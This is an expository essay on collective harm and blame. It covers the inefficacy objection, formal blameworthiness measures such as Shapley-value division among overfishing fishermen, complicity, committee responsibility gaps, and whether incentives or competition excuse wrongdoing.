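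The weak point is the step from "I don't know where I am in the count" to "my chance is 1 in 1,000". Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, challenges it with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. One purchase could therefore trigger another 5,000 shirts, and by Kagan's reasoning each purchase should lead, on average, to about one extra shirt. That would require about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st customer. Richard's sales record makes the real chance far smaller, so the expected effect of a purchase is practically zero.

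The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand. Budolfson argues that real supply chains are full of buffers. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants, and ranchers faced with lower prices may feed their cattle less rather than breed fewer. He adds that even if one purchase changed the price at a feedlot by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly change.

Whether a buffer spoils Kagan's argument depends on what it does to the size of the harm as well as to the chance.

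| Case | Chance of triggering the harm | Size of the harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| The buffer lowers the chance only | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| The buffer lowers the chance and enlarges the harm | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

Budolfson thinks that real markets are usually closer to the middle row, while Hedden thinks they are closer to the last. Hedden argues that a buffer leaves the thresholds for changes in production in place but spaces them further apart, so a purchase that crosses one has a larger effect. He adds that although ranchers may raise as many cattle as they can afford this year, lower profits leave them with less to spend next year and may persuade some to keep sheep for wool instead. Shoppers also know much less about the chicken trade than Budolfson tells us about Richard, and even industry experts could not say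 where its long-run thresholds lie. Finally, an expected harm of 0.01 might be enough to make the purchase wrong if a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than 100 times as much as the shopper gains by eating it.

Hedden admits that his argument fails where sellers keep their thresholds well away from normal demand, as Richard does. A customer can then know, without seeing any sales figures, that she is unlikely to trigger anything. He doubts that thousands of competing farmers behave like this. Voters, however, often know from opinion polls whether a race is close. The dispute is largely about facts, so "my purchase makes no difference" may be true of one product and false of another.

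Budolfson also points out that blaming people only for expected harm has an odd consequence. A farming company could breed and waste so many surplus animals that no single customer affected how many it bred. Its customers would then have less reason to avoid its meat, even though the company had become crueller.

Nefsky reports an argument made in some form by Budolfson and by Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong. Even if a Sunday drive pushed greenhouse gases past a threshold for worse floods, the emissions of an "entire planet of other people" would have done so a tiny fraction of a second later anyway. The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a delay that small might change where a storm strikes. But the change could as easily spare a town as destroy one, and Nefsky concludes that such chances cancel out. She allows one exception, though she thinks it highly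 unlikely. If global emissions peak and then fall, and the peak coincides with a threshold, each drive before it could make a real difference.

A tiny fraction of a second of harm may add up when it affects enough people. The world emits about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 1,100 tonnes a second, so a drive that emits 20 kilograms makes the world reach a threshold about 18 millionths of a second sooner. Suppose that crossing the threshold makes a billion people worse off from then on, and that the harm does not end sooner as well. The drive then adds nearly five hours of harm in total, though each person's share is far too short to notice. Those who think that Glover's bandits did harm one bean at a time should probably count those hours as harm. Nefsky would not, because she argues that a drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre and still make no difference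 to the damage the sea does.

### Where the arithmetic gives out

Hedden defends the expected-value reply in most realistic cases but shows that it does not cover every case. Suppose infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. Nobody can cross that threshold alone, because adding one to a finite number leaves it finite, so each person's chance of making things worse is exactly zero. Hedden is not much troubled by this, since we have no firm view about what people in such a situation should do.

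His other exception is closer to real life. Two outcomes can be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. Philosophers call such outcomes "on a par". A career in philosophy may be on a par with one in journalism, and an extra $100 a year in the philosophy job would not settle which is better. Hedden imagines a torture machine on which each flipped switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back again. Each setting might then be on a par with the one before it, although the last is far worse than the first. In that case, no single switch would make things worse, so there would be no triggering act. Climate change may be partly like this, because a little more warming makes some people less comfortable and others more so, and there may be no exact way to weigh these effects against each other.

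He shows that a person can still have reason not to flip. Suppose she and three others have switches, and as far as she knows it is equally likely that none, one, two or all three of the others will flip theirs. The total flipped will be 0, 1, 2 or 3 if she doesn't flip hers, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 if she does. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely either way, so the only difference is that not flipping gives a one in four chance of no pain and flipping gives a one in four chance of the worst pain, which makes not flipping clearly better.

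The result depends on a disputed theory of how to choose between options on a par. On a rival principle, she may do either if she is certain that neither will turn out better. The result also depends on her having no idea how many of the others will flip. Kagan's shopper was in a similar position, and Budolfson objected that real people often know more.

### One drive or fifty

Nefsky argues that the expected-value reply gives poor verdicts even if its calculations are correct. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies off for weekends and takes her SUV out for pleasure most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, walks or cycles nearly everywhere, and occasionally drives an old car to the woods for a hike. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's emit the same amount and give the same pleasure. Their expected harms and benefits are then equal, so on this reply either both drives are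 wrong, which seems too harsh on Green, or neither is, which seems too lenient on Lavish.

Defenders of expected value can say that Lavish deserves far more criticism than Green because she does the same wrong far more often. This doesn't satisfy Nefsky, who thinks Green does nothing wrong at all. She proposes that we have an "imperfect" obligation to keep our emissions low enough over time, which Green meets and Lavish does not. This fits how people usually judge each other, since a neighbour who disapproves of Lavish is unlikely to be thinking of one particular Sunday. But Nefsky doesn't specify how low is low enough. Her proposal also doesn't explain why a person's lifetime emissions should matter if they too make no noticeable difference, though she doesn't claim that it does.

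### Helping without making a difference

In a short account of her research in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. She therefore rejects the assumption that an act which makes no difference must be useless, which is what makes inefficacy seem to matter.

In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) argues that pouring a pint into the cart can help if, at the time, the sufferers could still either go without relief partly because too few people pour or get relief partly because enough people do. Asker illustrates the difference between helping and merely taking part with passengers who bail out a sinking ship. If pumps that never fail are about to start, the passengers' buckets may be part of what saves the ship, but each bucketful is superfluous because the ship was safe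 anyway. Without the pumps, the outcome is still open, and each bucketful helps.

In *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, James Fanciullo doubts that this explains our intuitions. He replaces the other 9,999 donors with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding one's own pint now seems pointless, although relief for the sufferers is exactly as likely as before. He then replaces the machine with 9,999 small ones, to show that the number of contributors does not explain this. If adding the pint still seems pointless, our original intuitions may have depended on the other donors being people. Fanciullo proposes that each of us ought to form a certain attitude towards the joint effort, and that someone who fails to do so is immoral or irrational.

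Asker objects that Nefsky's view gives a single shopper only a weak reason to help. On that view, a reason to help gets weaker as the contribution gets smaller and as the outcome becomes less open. New laws and cleaner technology will probably do more about climate change and factory farming than shoppers will, and too few shoppers may change their habits in time. One shopper then has a small chance of making a small contribution, which provides much the same weak reason that Nefsky found unsatisfactory in the expected-value reply. Asker grants that the helping view has the advantage of still applying if there are no thresholds to cross.

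In a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that any reply must appeal to usefulness of some kind. She is answering Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, who hold that you have a reason to contribute simply because it makes you one of the group that does the good. Her counterexample is a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money, but one passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, enough for three bars. A third passer-by has only a quarter, which would raise the total to $15.25, still enough for only three bars. Nefsky sees no moral reason to put it in just to be one of the contributors, and that seems right.

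Some philosophers would rather change the moral theory than look for hidden effects. In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) starts from the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences. Heproposes a "multi-agent" version of consequentialism to deal with collective action. Others want to condemn people for being uncooperative. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* objects that a group can do badly even if none of its members is uncooperative. This happened to the two impartial players in Basu's game, since each could stay at the worse option only because the other did.

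### What is left to blame

None of these replies shows that every defector in a large group shares the blame for the outcome. Kagan's comes closest, but it works only where the chance and the size of the harm are large enough. A critic who tells a Sunday driver that she caused a flood is probably wrong, and the driver can fairly say so, but that doesn't answer every complaint about what she did.

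A person whose choice makes no difference may still be to blame for knowingly joining in something harmful. Budolfson says that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong that would have happened anyway, so the buyer may be complicit. But complicity needs a more exact test, because adding to the cause of a harm can't be enough by itself. In Nefsky's example, a villain floods a canal to drown a man, and a bystander gets in to rescue the man. Her body raises the water level very slightly, but nobody would say that she had joined the villain.

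Another complaint is unfairness. A visitor who drops her wrapper in a clean park enjoys the result of other people's effort without making any herself, even if nobody ever sees the wrapper. Fanciullo, following Nefsky, objects to treating fairness as a reason to contribute. In the desert case, if the only thing wrong with keeping my pint is that the others have given theirs up, I could fix that by pouring mine on the ground. This is a serious problem for using fairness to explain why we should help the thirsty, but less of one for using it to decide whether the visitor deserves blame. She took a benefit that others worked for and refused to do her share, and they can resent that without believing that her wrapper spoiled the park. The complaint is weaker against someone who keeps her pint in the desert, because the donors get nothing back from the cart.

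A critic may also blame the driver for not caring whether she does harm. Sinnott-Armstrong asks why it should be a vice to have fun in a way that harms nobody, and Nefsky agrees that someone who withholds a coin she knows would make no difference shows no lack of concern. The charge therefore depends on what the driver believed and whether she had tried to find out. If she thought her drive might well do harm and went anyway, she was indifferent even if it did none. If she considered the question honestly and concluded that one drive does nothing, she may be mistaken, but her critics need other evidence that she does not care. They could look at how she acts when her choices plainly matter to someone, or at whether she supports the fuel tax that would make her own Sunday drives more expensive.

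## How can blame be divided when many people caused the harm together?

When many people cause a harm together, a critic may be sure that somebody is to blame without knowing whom to blame, or how much. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) illustrates it with 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he sees no point in holding back. All 100 overfish, and the fish die.

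Several philosophers and computer scientists have defined blameworthiness or responsibility precisely enough to apply to this case. Their conclusions range from almost nobody being to blame at all to all 100 people being responsible.

### The chance of making a difference

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, score a person's blameworthiness for a bad outcome from 0 to 1. They compare what he did with something else he could have done, and ask how much likelier his act made the outcome and how much more the alternative would have cost him in effort, time, distress or danger. The score is

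(increase in the chance of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N.

N is a number larger than the cost of any act available to him, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If he had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest score.

Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, Bob raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1. If we set N only slightly above the cost of dying, the second part of the formula is close to 0, and so is Bob's score.

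The formula counts only *extra* cost, which can be harsh. Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, imagine a passer-by who could spend 1,000 yuan on an injured girl's medical bill but is on his way to buy a wheelchair for his own ill child at the same price. Helping the girl would cost him nothing extra, so if he buys the wheelchair, the formula makes no allowance for what he would have given up to help her. Cao and Naumov think the full 1,000 yuan is probably the better measure here, but they accept extra cost as the right measure for a firm that could have prevented an accident by spending slightly more on safety.

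The formula doesn't have to use the chances the person had in mind. If a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and his patient dies, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the risk he would have seen if he had read them.

A fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If he thinks each of them has a 10 per cent chance of overfishing, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly nine is about 1 in 8. At 20 per cent it is about 1 in 600, and at 30 per cent about 1 in 2.6 million. A man who expects nearly everyone to overfish therefore gets a blame score of almost zero, while a man who thought well of his neighbours and overfished anyway gets a much higher score for the same catch. The first man can't be faulted for having too low an opinion of people because, as Friedenberg and Halpern point out, his prediction was correct.

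Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are uneasy about this result. If 100 men caught about the same amount, it seems natural to give each a hundredth of the blame, but their formula can give each far less. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent scores close to 1, because together they could easily have saved the fish.

### Belonging to a group that was enough

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reach the opposite conclusion. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if he chose freely, his conduct was a causal factor in it, and he had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Under a test they borrow from legal theory, an act is a causal factor if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. For example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though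 two could have managed. No particular walker was needed, but each one's act counts as a causal factor because he belonged to a pair that was strong enough and would have failed without him.

The same reasoning applies to the lake. Overfishing by any one fisherman and any nine others was enough to kill the fish, but overfishing by those nine alone was not. Each of the 100 men was therefore a causal factor.

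Braham and van Hees judge whether a person had a better option by counting, for each option, the realistic situations in which choosing it would not make him a causal factor in the harm. They call this number the option's avoidance potential. If every fisherman gains by overfishing whatever the others do, the only realistic situation is that all the others overfish. A fisherman who overfishes is then a causal factor and one who holds back is not, so overfishing has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding back has 1. A fisherman who overfishes is responsible for the harm if it was also reasonable to demand that he hold back. That demand would be unreasonable if his family would starve, but anyone who overfished when he could have managed on a smaller catch is responsible.

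Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree with Braham and van Hees that each fisherman is part of the cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, though, he is blameworthy to the extent that he could have made the fish more likely to survive. Braham and van Hees require only that he could have avoided taking part in killing them. They also deliberately judge only whether he is responsible, not how much, so it would be consistent to say that every fisherman is responsible, but only slightly.

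That compromise is harder to accept in another of their examples, where two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment and each would have fired whatever the other did. If each was certain that the other would fire, the 2018 formula assigns both of them zero blame. Braham and van Hees hold both responsible, since either could have put his rifle down and had no part in the death. They are surely right about the snipers, which suggests that blame depends on more than the chance of changing the outcome.

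Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, also thinks that an act can be a cause without changing what happens, because it can make the outcome more secure. When all 100 men overfish, 91 of them would have to change their minds to save the fish. If one had already held back, 90 more would be enough, so each man who overfishes adds one to the number who would have to change their minds. But Gunnemyr thinks a man is blameworthy for the outcome only if some fault in his will, such as caring too little, was among its causes.

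Under the stricter definition in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), a group is to blame for an outcome if it could have made sure that the outcome did not happen. Any 91 fishermen meet this condition, because if they all hold back, at most nine are left to overfish. No smaller group meets it, so no single fisherman does either.

On definitions of this kind, the order in which people choose can decide who is responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which pollution from three factories kills the fish. If the factories choose at the same time, none of them is responsible, because none could have prevented the deaths alone. If they choose one after another, the result may depend on the last factory, which is then responsible if the fish die. The paper therefore treats simultaneous choice as probably the worst arrangement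 for anyone who wants to hold individuals responsible. But taking turns would not have helped at the lake. When the tenth man overfished, 90 others were still to come, so he could not have guaranteed the fish's survival by holding back, and by the time the last man chose, the fish were already lost.

### Scoring the group first

Friedenberg and Halpern keep the 2018 formula but apply it first to the whole group. They replace one man's alternative with what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating, for instance by fining anyone who overfished or installing sensors to measure each catch. The cost now includes getting everyone to cooperate. If no two fishermen speak the same language, that cost is enormous and the group's blame score is close to 0. The score depends on whether the men could have organised and at what cost, not on whether they wanted to.

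Suppose coordination would have cut the risk to the fish from 1 to 0.1 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100. The group then scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

To divide the group's score among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. If the fishermen join the group one at a time, each may raise its score by a different amount depending on when he joins. His share is the average of that amount over all possible orders. If all 100 fishermen are interchangeable, each gets 0.72 ÷ 100 = 0.0072.

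The method is more informative when members differ. Suppose there are only three fishermen, and Ana owns the only patrol boat. Groups without her can't enforce a limit, so they score 0. Ana and one other score 0.36, and all three score 0.72. Ana is equally likely to join first, second or last, adding 0, 0.36 or 0.72, so her share is the average, 0.36. Each of the others adds 0.36 if Ana has already joined, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise, so each has a share of 0.18. Ana gets twice as much blame as either of them, which seems fair if she could have organised the others and did not.

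Friedenberg and Halpern chose the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three conditions, as the economist Peyton Young showed in 1985. The shares must add up to the group's score. Renaming people must not change their shares. And if someone adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, her share in the first situation must be at least as large as her share in the second.

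They test the method on a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone wants the bill to pass, but members may gain by voting no if it passes anyway. Five vote no, and it fails. The first member in the table below thought each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also thought any number of members could lobby together. She expected each lobbyist to add 100 to the total cost and 5 percentage points to everybody's chance of voting yes, so three lobbyists would add 15 points at a total cost of 300. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000. The other rows change one thing at a time.

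| Member | Group's score | Her own score |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, with the beliefs and costs above | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Could have changed her vote for 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thought each lobbyist would add only 3 points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Thought the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Two of the results are surprising. The member with less faith in lobbying gets slightly more blame than the first member, although the group gets less. This is because her own vote mattered more if lobbying was unlikely to work. The member who voted yes also gets a little blame, since she too could have lobbied the others. Each row depends on one member's beliefs, so the total of the seven scores need not be meaningful unless everyone sees the situation in the same way.

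*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats another criticism of dividing blame by the Shapley value, that people who contribute more to a shared task may get more of the blame when it fails. The philosopher David Cooper would have objected to dividing the blame at all. In 1968 he compared some group wrongs to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount supplied by each.

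### Does blame shrink as groups grow?

A score of 0.0072 is only slightly better than almost zero. If the lake had 1,000 fishermen and the group's score were still 0.72, each fisherman's score would be 0.00072, a tenth as much, although he had done exactly the same thing.

Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, reject the "pie model", on which each bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of blame for people to share. They imagine someone who deliberately causes a harm together with others, then replace the others with advanced robots while keeping her intention and contribution the same. She seems equally blameworthy in both cases. If so, other people's involvement does not in itself reduce her blame, and there is no reason to require, as Friedenberg and Halpern do, that the shares add up to a fixed total.

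The pie model also makes blame depend on luck. If a fisherman's blame matched his share in causing the harm, it would fall every time a stranger started overfishing too. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein argues that some natural ways of connecting blame with causal shares commit us to a new kind of moral luck, which she calls "proportionality luck".

Friedenberg and Halpern could reply that their score measures how blameworthy someone is for an outcome, not how bad the outcome was. Losing a lake that feeds 1,000 families is worse than losing one that feeds 100, so a smaller share of the blame for it may be just as serious. That reply is fair when the harm grows with the group, but it does not help when 100 people murder one man, since hardly anyone would say that each of them committed only a hundredth of a murder.

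Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed amount. If the dead fish were worth 100,000 francs, the fishermen's victims should not collect that sum from each of the 100 men. Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who must then try to get some of it back from the rest. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez showed in 2016 that in some cases of this kind the Shapley value gives reasonable results that fit some earlier court decisions. The Shapley value is probably better suited to dividing compensation than blame.

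Group size can still affect blame indirectly. In a large group, a member usually has less influence over the others, finds it harder to organise them and knows less about what they are doing. These limits on what she could do and know would reduce her blame even if nobody else deserved any.

Acting together may make people more blameworthy than acting separately. Blomberg and Hindriks compare two pairs of bank robbers. The first pair plan a raid together, and one threatens the staff while the other threatens the customers. The second pair work independently, but each notices the other's plan and strikes at the same time because it improves their chances. Both pairs are responsible for everything stolen. Blomberg and Hindriks think the partners are typically more blameworthy because each also intends the other's crime to succeed, but they admit that not everyone they asked shared this intuition.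 If they are right, 100 fishermen who agreed to strip the lake deserve more blame than 100 who each overfished because they expected the others to.

### Complicity

Many people would blame the fishermen without calculating anything, because each of them knowingly took part. Christopher Kutz defended a similar view in *Complicity* (2000). Under his Complicity Principle, a person who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for it, however little difference she makes. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and none of them alone could have saved the city by refusing to fly.

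The fishermen fit this principle less well than the airmen do, because they had no common mission and each would have preferred the others to stay ashore. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, widens Kutz's principle. He holds that people are blameworthy for a collective harm insofar as they *knowingly* participate in it, whether or not they causally contribute to it.

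Suppose one fisherman went out to overfish with the rest, but his net tore and he caught nothing. On Braham and van Hees's test, he is not responsible for the dead fish, because his fishing was not part of any set of actions that was enough to kill them. Lawson can still blame him. It seems wrong for a torn net to make him a better man than his neighbours, but it also seems odd to blame him for killing fish he never touched. Perhaps he is as blameworthy as they are, but for trying to overfish and not for the result.

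In 1968, Joel Feinberg discussed a similar case, in which every member of a group has the same fault but, by chance, only one member's fault leads to harm. He thought many people would be inclined to hold the whole group liable. But he warned against doing so without looking at each situation, because members differ in how much initiative they take, how important their task is and how much authority they have.

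A theory of complicity also has to define taking part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Gregory Mellema counts commanding a wrong, advising it, consenting to it, praising it and failing to stop it. At the lake, these categories could include a merchant who congratulates the men on their catch and a harbour master who lets the boats go out. If failing to stop others is always enough, they could also include nearly everyone in the village. A critic who wants to blame particular people therefore has to show that they had some power or duty to stop the fishing.

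### Groups that never organised

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a "random collection" of strangers can be to blame for doing nothing. She had in mind people who watch an attacker beat or kill someone. One bystander alone may be unable to stop him, but several could together. In her view, the bystanders are responsible for failing to form a group that could act.

The usual objection is that an unorganised crowd cannot make decisions, so only its members can be held responsible. Peter French distinguished collections of people from organisations such as companies, which have procedures for making decisions and keep their identity when their members change. Stanley Bates replied to Held in 1971 that her bystanders were not really a random collection, because they faced the same problem and could talk to each other. This seems to support her conclusion about the bystanders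 but limit how far it extends. The fishermen also share a problem and can talk to each other, but the world's drivers could hardly all do so.

Friedenberg and Halpern's cost of coordination is a rough measure of this difference. Bystanders who only have to shout "Grab his arms!" could coordinate with almost no effort, so as a group they score high on blame. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, being able to prevent a harm is not enough to make a group responsible for it. The group must also have had a duty to prevent it, which is harder to show when the group has not yet formed and could prevent many other harms instead.

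In *Collective Blameworthiness and the Group's Perspective*, Blomberg and Petersson (2024) argue that an unorganised group can be to blame even if none of its members has done anything wrong. In their example, parents can either pay a school tax or spend the money on private lessons. If enough of them pay, the village has a public school, which is better for the children than the private lessons their parents can afford. Far too few parents pay. One more payment would not save the school, and it would leave that parent's children with no education at all. Each parent is therefore right not to pay, but together they give their children a much worse education than the public school would have provided.

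Blomberg and Petersson say that such parents can violate a duty they have together, provided that each can consider what "we" ought to do from the group's point of view. A parent may then face a real conflict between what she ought to do for her own children, given how the others behave, and what she ought to do as one of the parents. If someone objects that each parent should at least have tried to persuade the others, Blomberg and Petersson answer that she may know it would be useless, and that the parents could still have a duty together even if she should have tried.

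Blaming such a group may seem unfair to its members, because a group can feel guilt only through them, and John Stuart Mill regarded guilt as a kind of punishment. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948. Blomberg and Petersson reply that a parent can feel guilty from the group's point of view, for what *we* did, without believing that she herself did wrong. This explains how the feeling can make sense, but it may not answer the charge of unfairness. Guilt of this kind presumably hurts too, and a parent who spent years campaigning for the school might reasonably ask why she should feel it.

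### A committee with nobody to blame

Organised groups raise a different difficulty. In a 2007 paper, Philip Pettit described a three-member workplace committee that must decide whether the workers should take a pay cut to buy a safety device. The cut goes ahead if a majority agrees on each of three points: the danger is serious, the device works and the workers can bear the loss. All the members vote honestly.

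| Claim | Member A | Member B | Member C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Accepted, 2 to 1 |
| The device works | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Accepted, 2 to 1 |
| The workers can bear the loss | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees | Accepted, 2 to 1 |
| The pay cut is justified | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | Never put to a vote |

Each of the three points wins by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes ahead, although every member thinks it unjustified. Pettit argues that if the spouses of the poorest workers complain that the cut is unfair, they can blame only the committee as a whole. Each member can truthfully say that she opposed the cut and could not have foreseen what the voting procedure would do.

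Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on whether the members could reasonably have voted against their own beliefs. Each of them was a causal factor in the pay cut, and each could have avoided being one by voting no on all three points. Even a single false answer would have been enough. If A had denied that the danger was serious, that point would have lost by two votes to one. All three are responsible if it is reasonable to expect members to vote tactically. Otherwise, none of them had an acceptable alternative, and Pettit is right.

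They are more reluctant to demand tactical voting when a committee decides questions of fact, especially if its members serve as experts, than when it settles a conflict of values or interests. Pettit's case is mostly about facts, so he may well be right about it. A fishing cooperative voting on how to share a smaller catch is mostly dealing with interests, so its members would find it harder to defend themselves by saying they had voted honestly.

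Pettit's committee has a responsibility gap: the group is responsible for the outcome, but no individual is. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Braham and van Hees later proved that a committee of this general kind can rule out both gaps and "fragmentation" only if one member dictates the decision. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different features of the result. Few groups would accept a dictator just to avoid both problems.

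The opposite of a gap is diffusion, in which more than one party is responsible for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of a failed bill in the United States, for which the President and Congress can both be responsible, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. The paper treats diffusion as something to minimise, so that it is clear who must answer for a decision. If the pie model is wrong, however, holding both fully responsible is not unjust, and the problem with diffusion is the practical one that each can blame the other.

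Braham and van Hees also note that the verdict can change if we consider what people did before the vote. Someone who voted against a decision may still be partly responsible for it if the committee could not have met without her. The choice of rules can also change the verdict. Pettit's three workers did not foresee that their procedure could impose a pay cut none of them wanted, but if they keep the procedure and it happens again, they can no longer say they did not foresee it.

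## Do incentives, competition or "someone else would do it" excuse a person?

A fisherman who overfished may admit that he helped deplete the fish but think that nobody should blame him. He might say that the others would have overfished anyway and left him with nothing, that he could not afford a smaller catch, or that someone else would have caught any fish he spared. People often group these excuses together as "competition" or "the incentives", but they depend on different facts, so a person can be right about one and wrong about the others.

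### Making oneself prey

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a man who keeps his word where nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others" and brings about his own ruin. Hobbes thought that reason requires everyone to seek peace and keep their agreements. He held that we must always want people to follow these rules, but that we have to act on them ourselves only when it is safe. If he was right, someone who defects because he has no assurance that others will cooperate does nothing wrong, so he is justified and not merely excused.

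Hobbes set a limit to this. He argued that someone who has enough security that others will keep the rules, but breaks them anyway, wants war rather than peace. He also imagined a fool who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that breaking it is unreasonable once the other side has done its part or a government is ready to enforce it, because a known cheat can stay in an alliance only if his allies make a mistake.

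How sure a person needs to be that others will contribute depends on what she stands to lose. In the assurance version of the token game, a player can keep a certain 20 tokens, or contribute them and get 32 if all three other players contribute and nothing otherwise. If she wants the highest average income, she should contribute only if she thinks the chance that all three will is at least 62.5 per cent. If she thinks each of them is 80 per cent likely to contribute, independently of the rest, the chance that all three will is only 51 per cent, and she can reasonably keep her tokens. To reach 62.5 per cent, she would need to be about 86 per cent sure of each.

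In the ordinary token game, a player gains 12 by keeping her tokens even if she knows that the other three will contribute. If she would keep them even then, she can't explain her choice by a lack of assurance. That excuse is often sincere, since about half the players in experiments give more when others do. But a critic can check it by looking at what she did once she had the assurance.

The plea also works better against some accusers than others. A cyclist who dopes because he believes his rivals do has a fair answer to the rivals who dope, but not to those who ride clean. Two factories that pour waste into the same river may each have good reason to distrust the other, but that is a weaker answer to the villagers downstream, who never threatened either of them.

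Hobbes held that the duty to want peace never lapses, so someone who excuses himself because he can't be sure others will cooperate should at least take low-risk steps that might give him that assurance. A fisherman can show the others his catch, or offer to stop if they stop. He can also keep his boat in harbour for one day to see whether anybody follows, which risks a day's income but won't ruin him.

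### What restraint costs

An incentive explains why someone acted as she did, but it does not by itself excuse her. If it did, we could never blame anyone for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma or for committing burglary. An incentive excuses her only if it deprives her of a fair opportunity to do otherwise, and it does so only if acting differently would have required a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask of her.

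Suppose a skipper has to halve his catch to protect the fish stock. If that would leave his children hungry, he has at least an excuse for refusing, and probably a justification. If he would only have to put off buying a second boat, he has neither. Many real cases fall in between, as when he would lose the business but could find work ashore. It then matters how much harm he does, because a threat to his livelihood might excuse an oversized catch but not a forged safety certificate that puts his crew at risk. A skipper who borrowed heavily for a bigger boat, knowing that the stock was shrinking, also has a weaker excuse than one whose engine failed.

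Companies also use cost as an excuse, but a company can go bankrupt without ruining anyone who works there. Managers who say that restraint would have put the firm out of business still have to explain what would have happened to people.

Scientists often blame incentives when they cut corners, for instance by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result. Yarkoni (2018) attacked this habit in *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*. His main example is Diederik Stapel, who fabricated the data in more than 50 publications and later said that he "did not withstand the pressure to score". Yarkoni had never heard a colleague accept this as a justification. Stapel's colleagues worked under the same pressure without inventing data, so the pressure was not irresistible, and Yarkoni concludes that researchers should not use it to excuse smaller offences either.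 *Incentives are for losers*, a later essay on the blog Experimental History, similarly complains that talk of bad incentives implies that people ought to obey them.

Yarkoni's conclusion is a little hasty, because an excuse can be good enough for a small wrong but not for a large one. Austin remarked that inadvertence may excuse treading on a snail, but not on a baby. Pressure that does not excuse fraud at all might still partly excuse a junior researcher who leaves a failed study out of a paper.

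Yarkoni also thinks that researchers exaggerate how much honesty would harm their careers. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a graduate student's chance of a permanent post from 7 to 11 per cent. If so, she will probably have to leave academia whether or not she cuts corners, so she is not choosing between her integrity and a career. And because there are only so many posts, if she does get one this way, someone who did the work properly misses out.

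These figures are guesses, though, and Yarkoni himself criticises others for having no data. One junior researcher replied in the comments that assessors of fellowship applications must give 50 to 85 per cent of the marks for the number of papers and the standing of the journals, and none for sharing data. The researcher was also sometimes ordered to p-hack and got into trouble for resisting. Someone in that position has a much better excuse than the boss who gives the orders.

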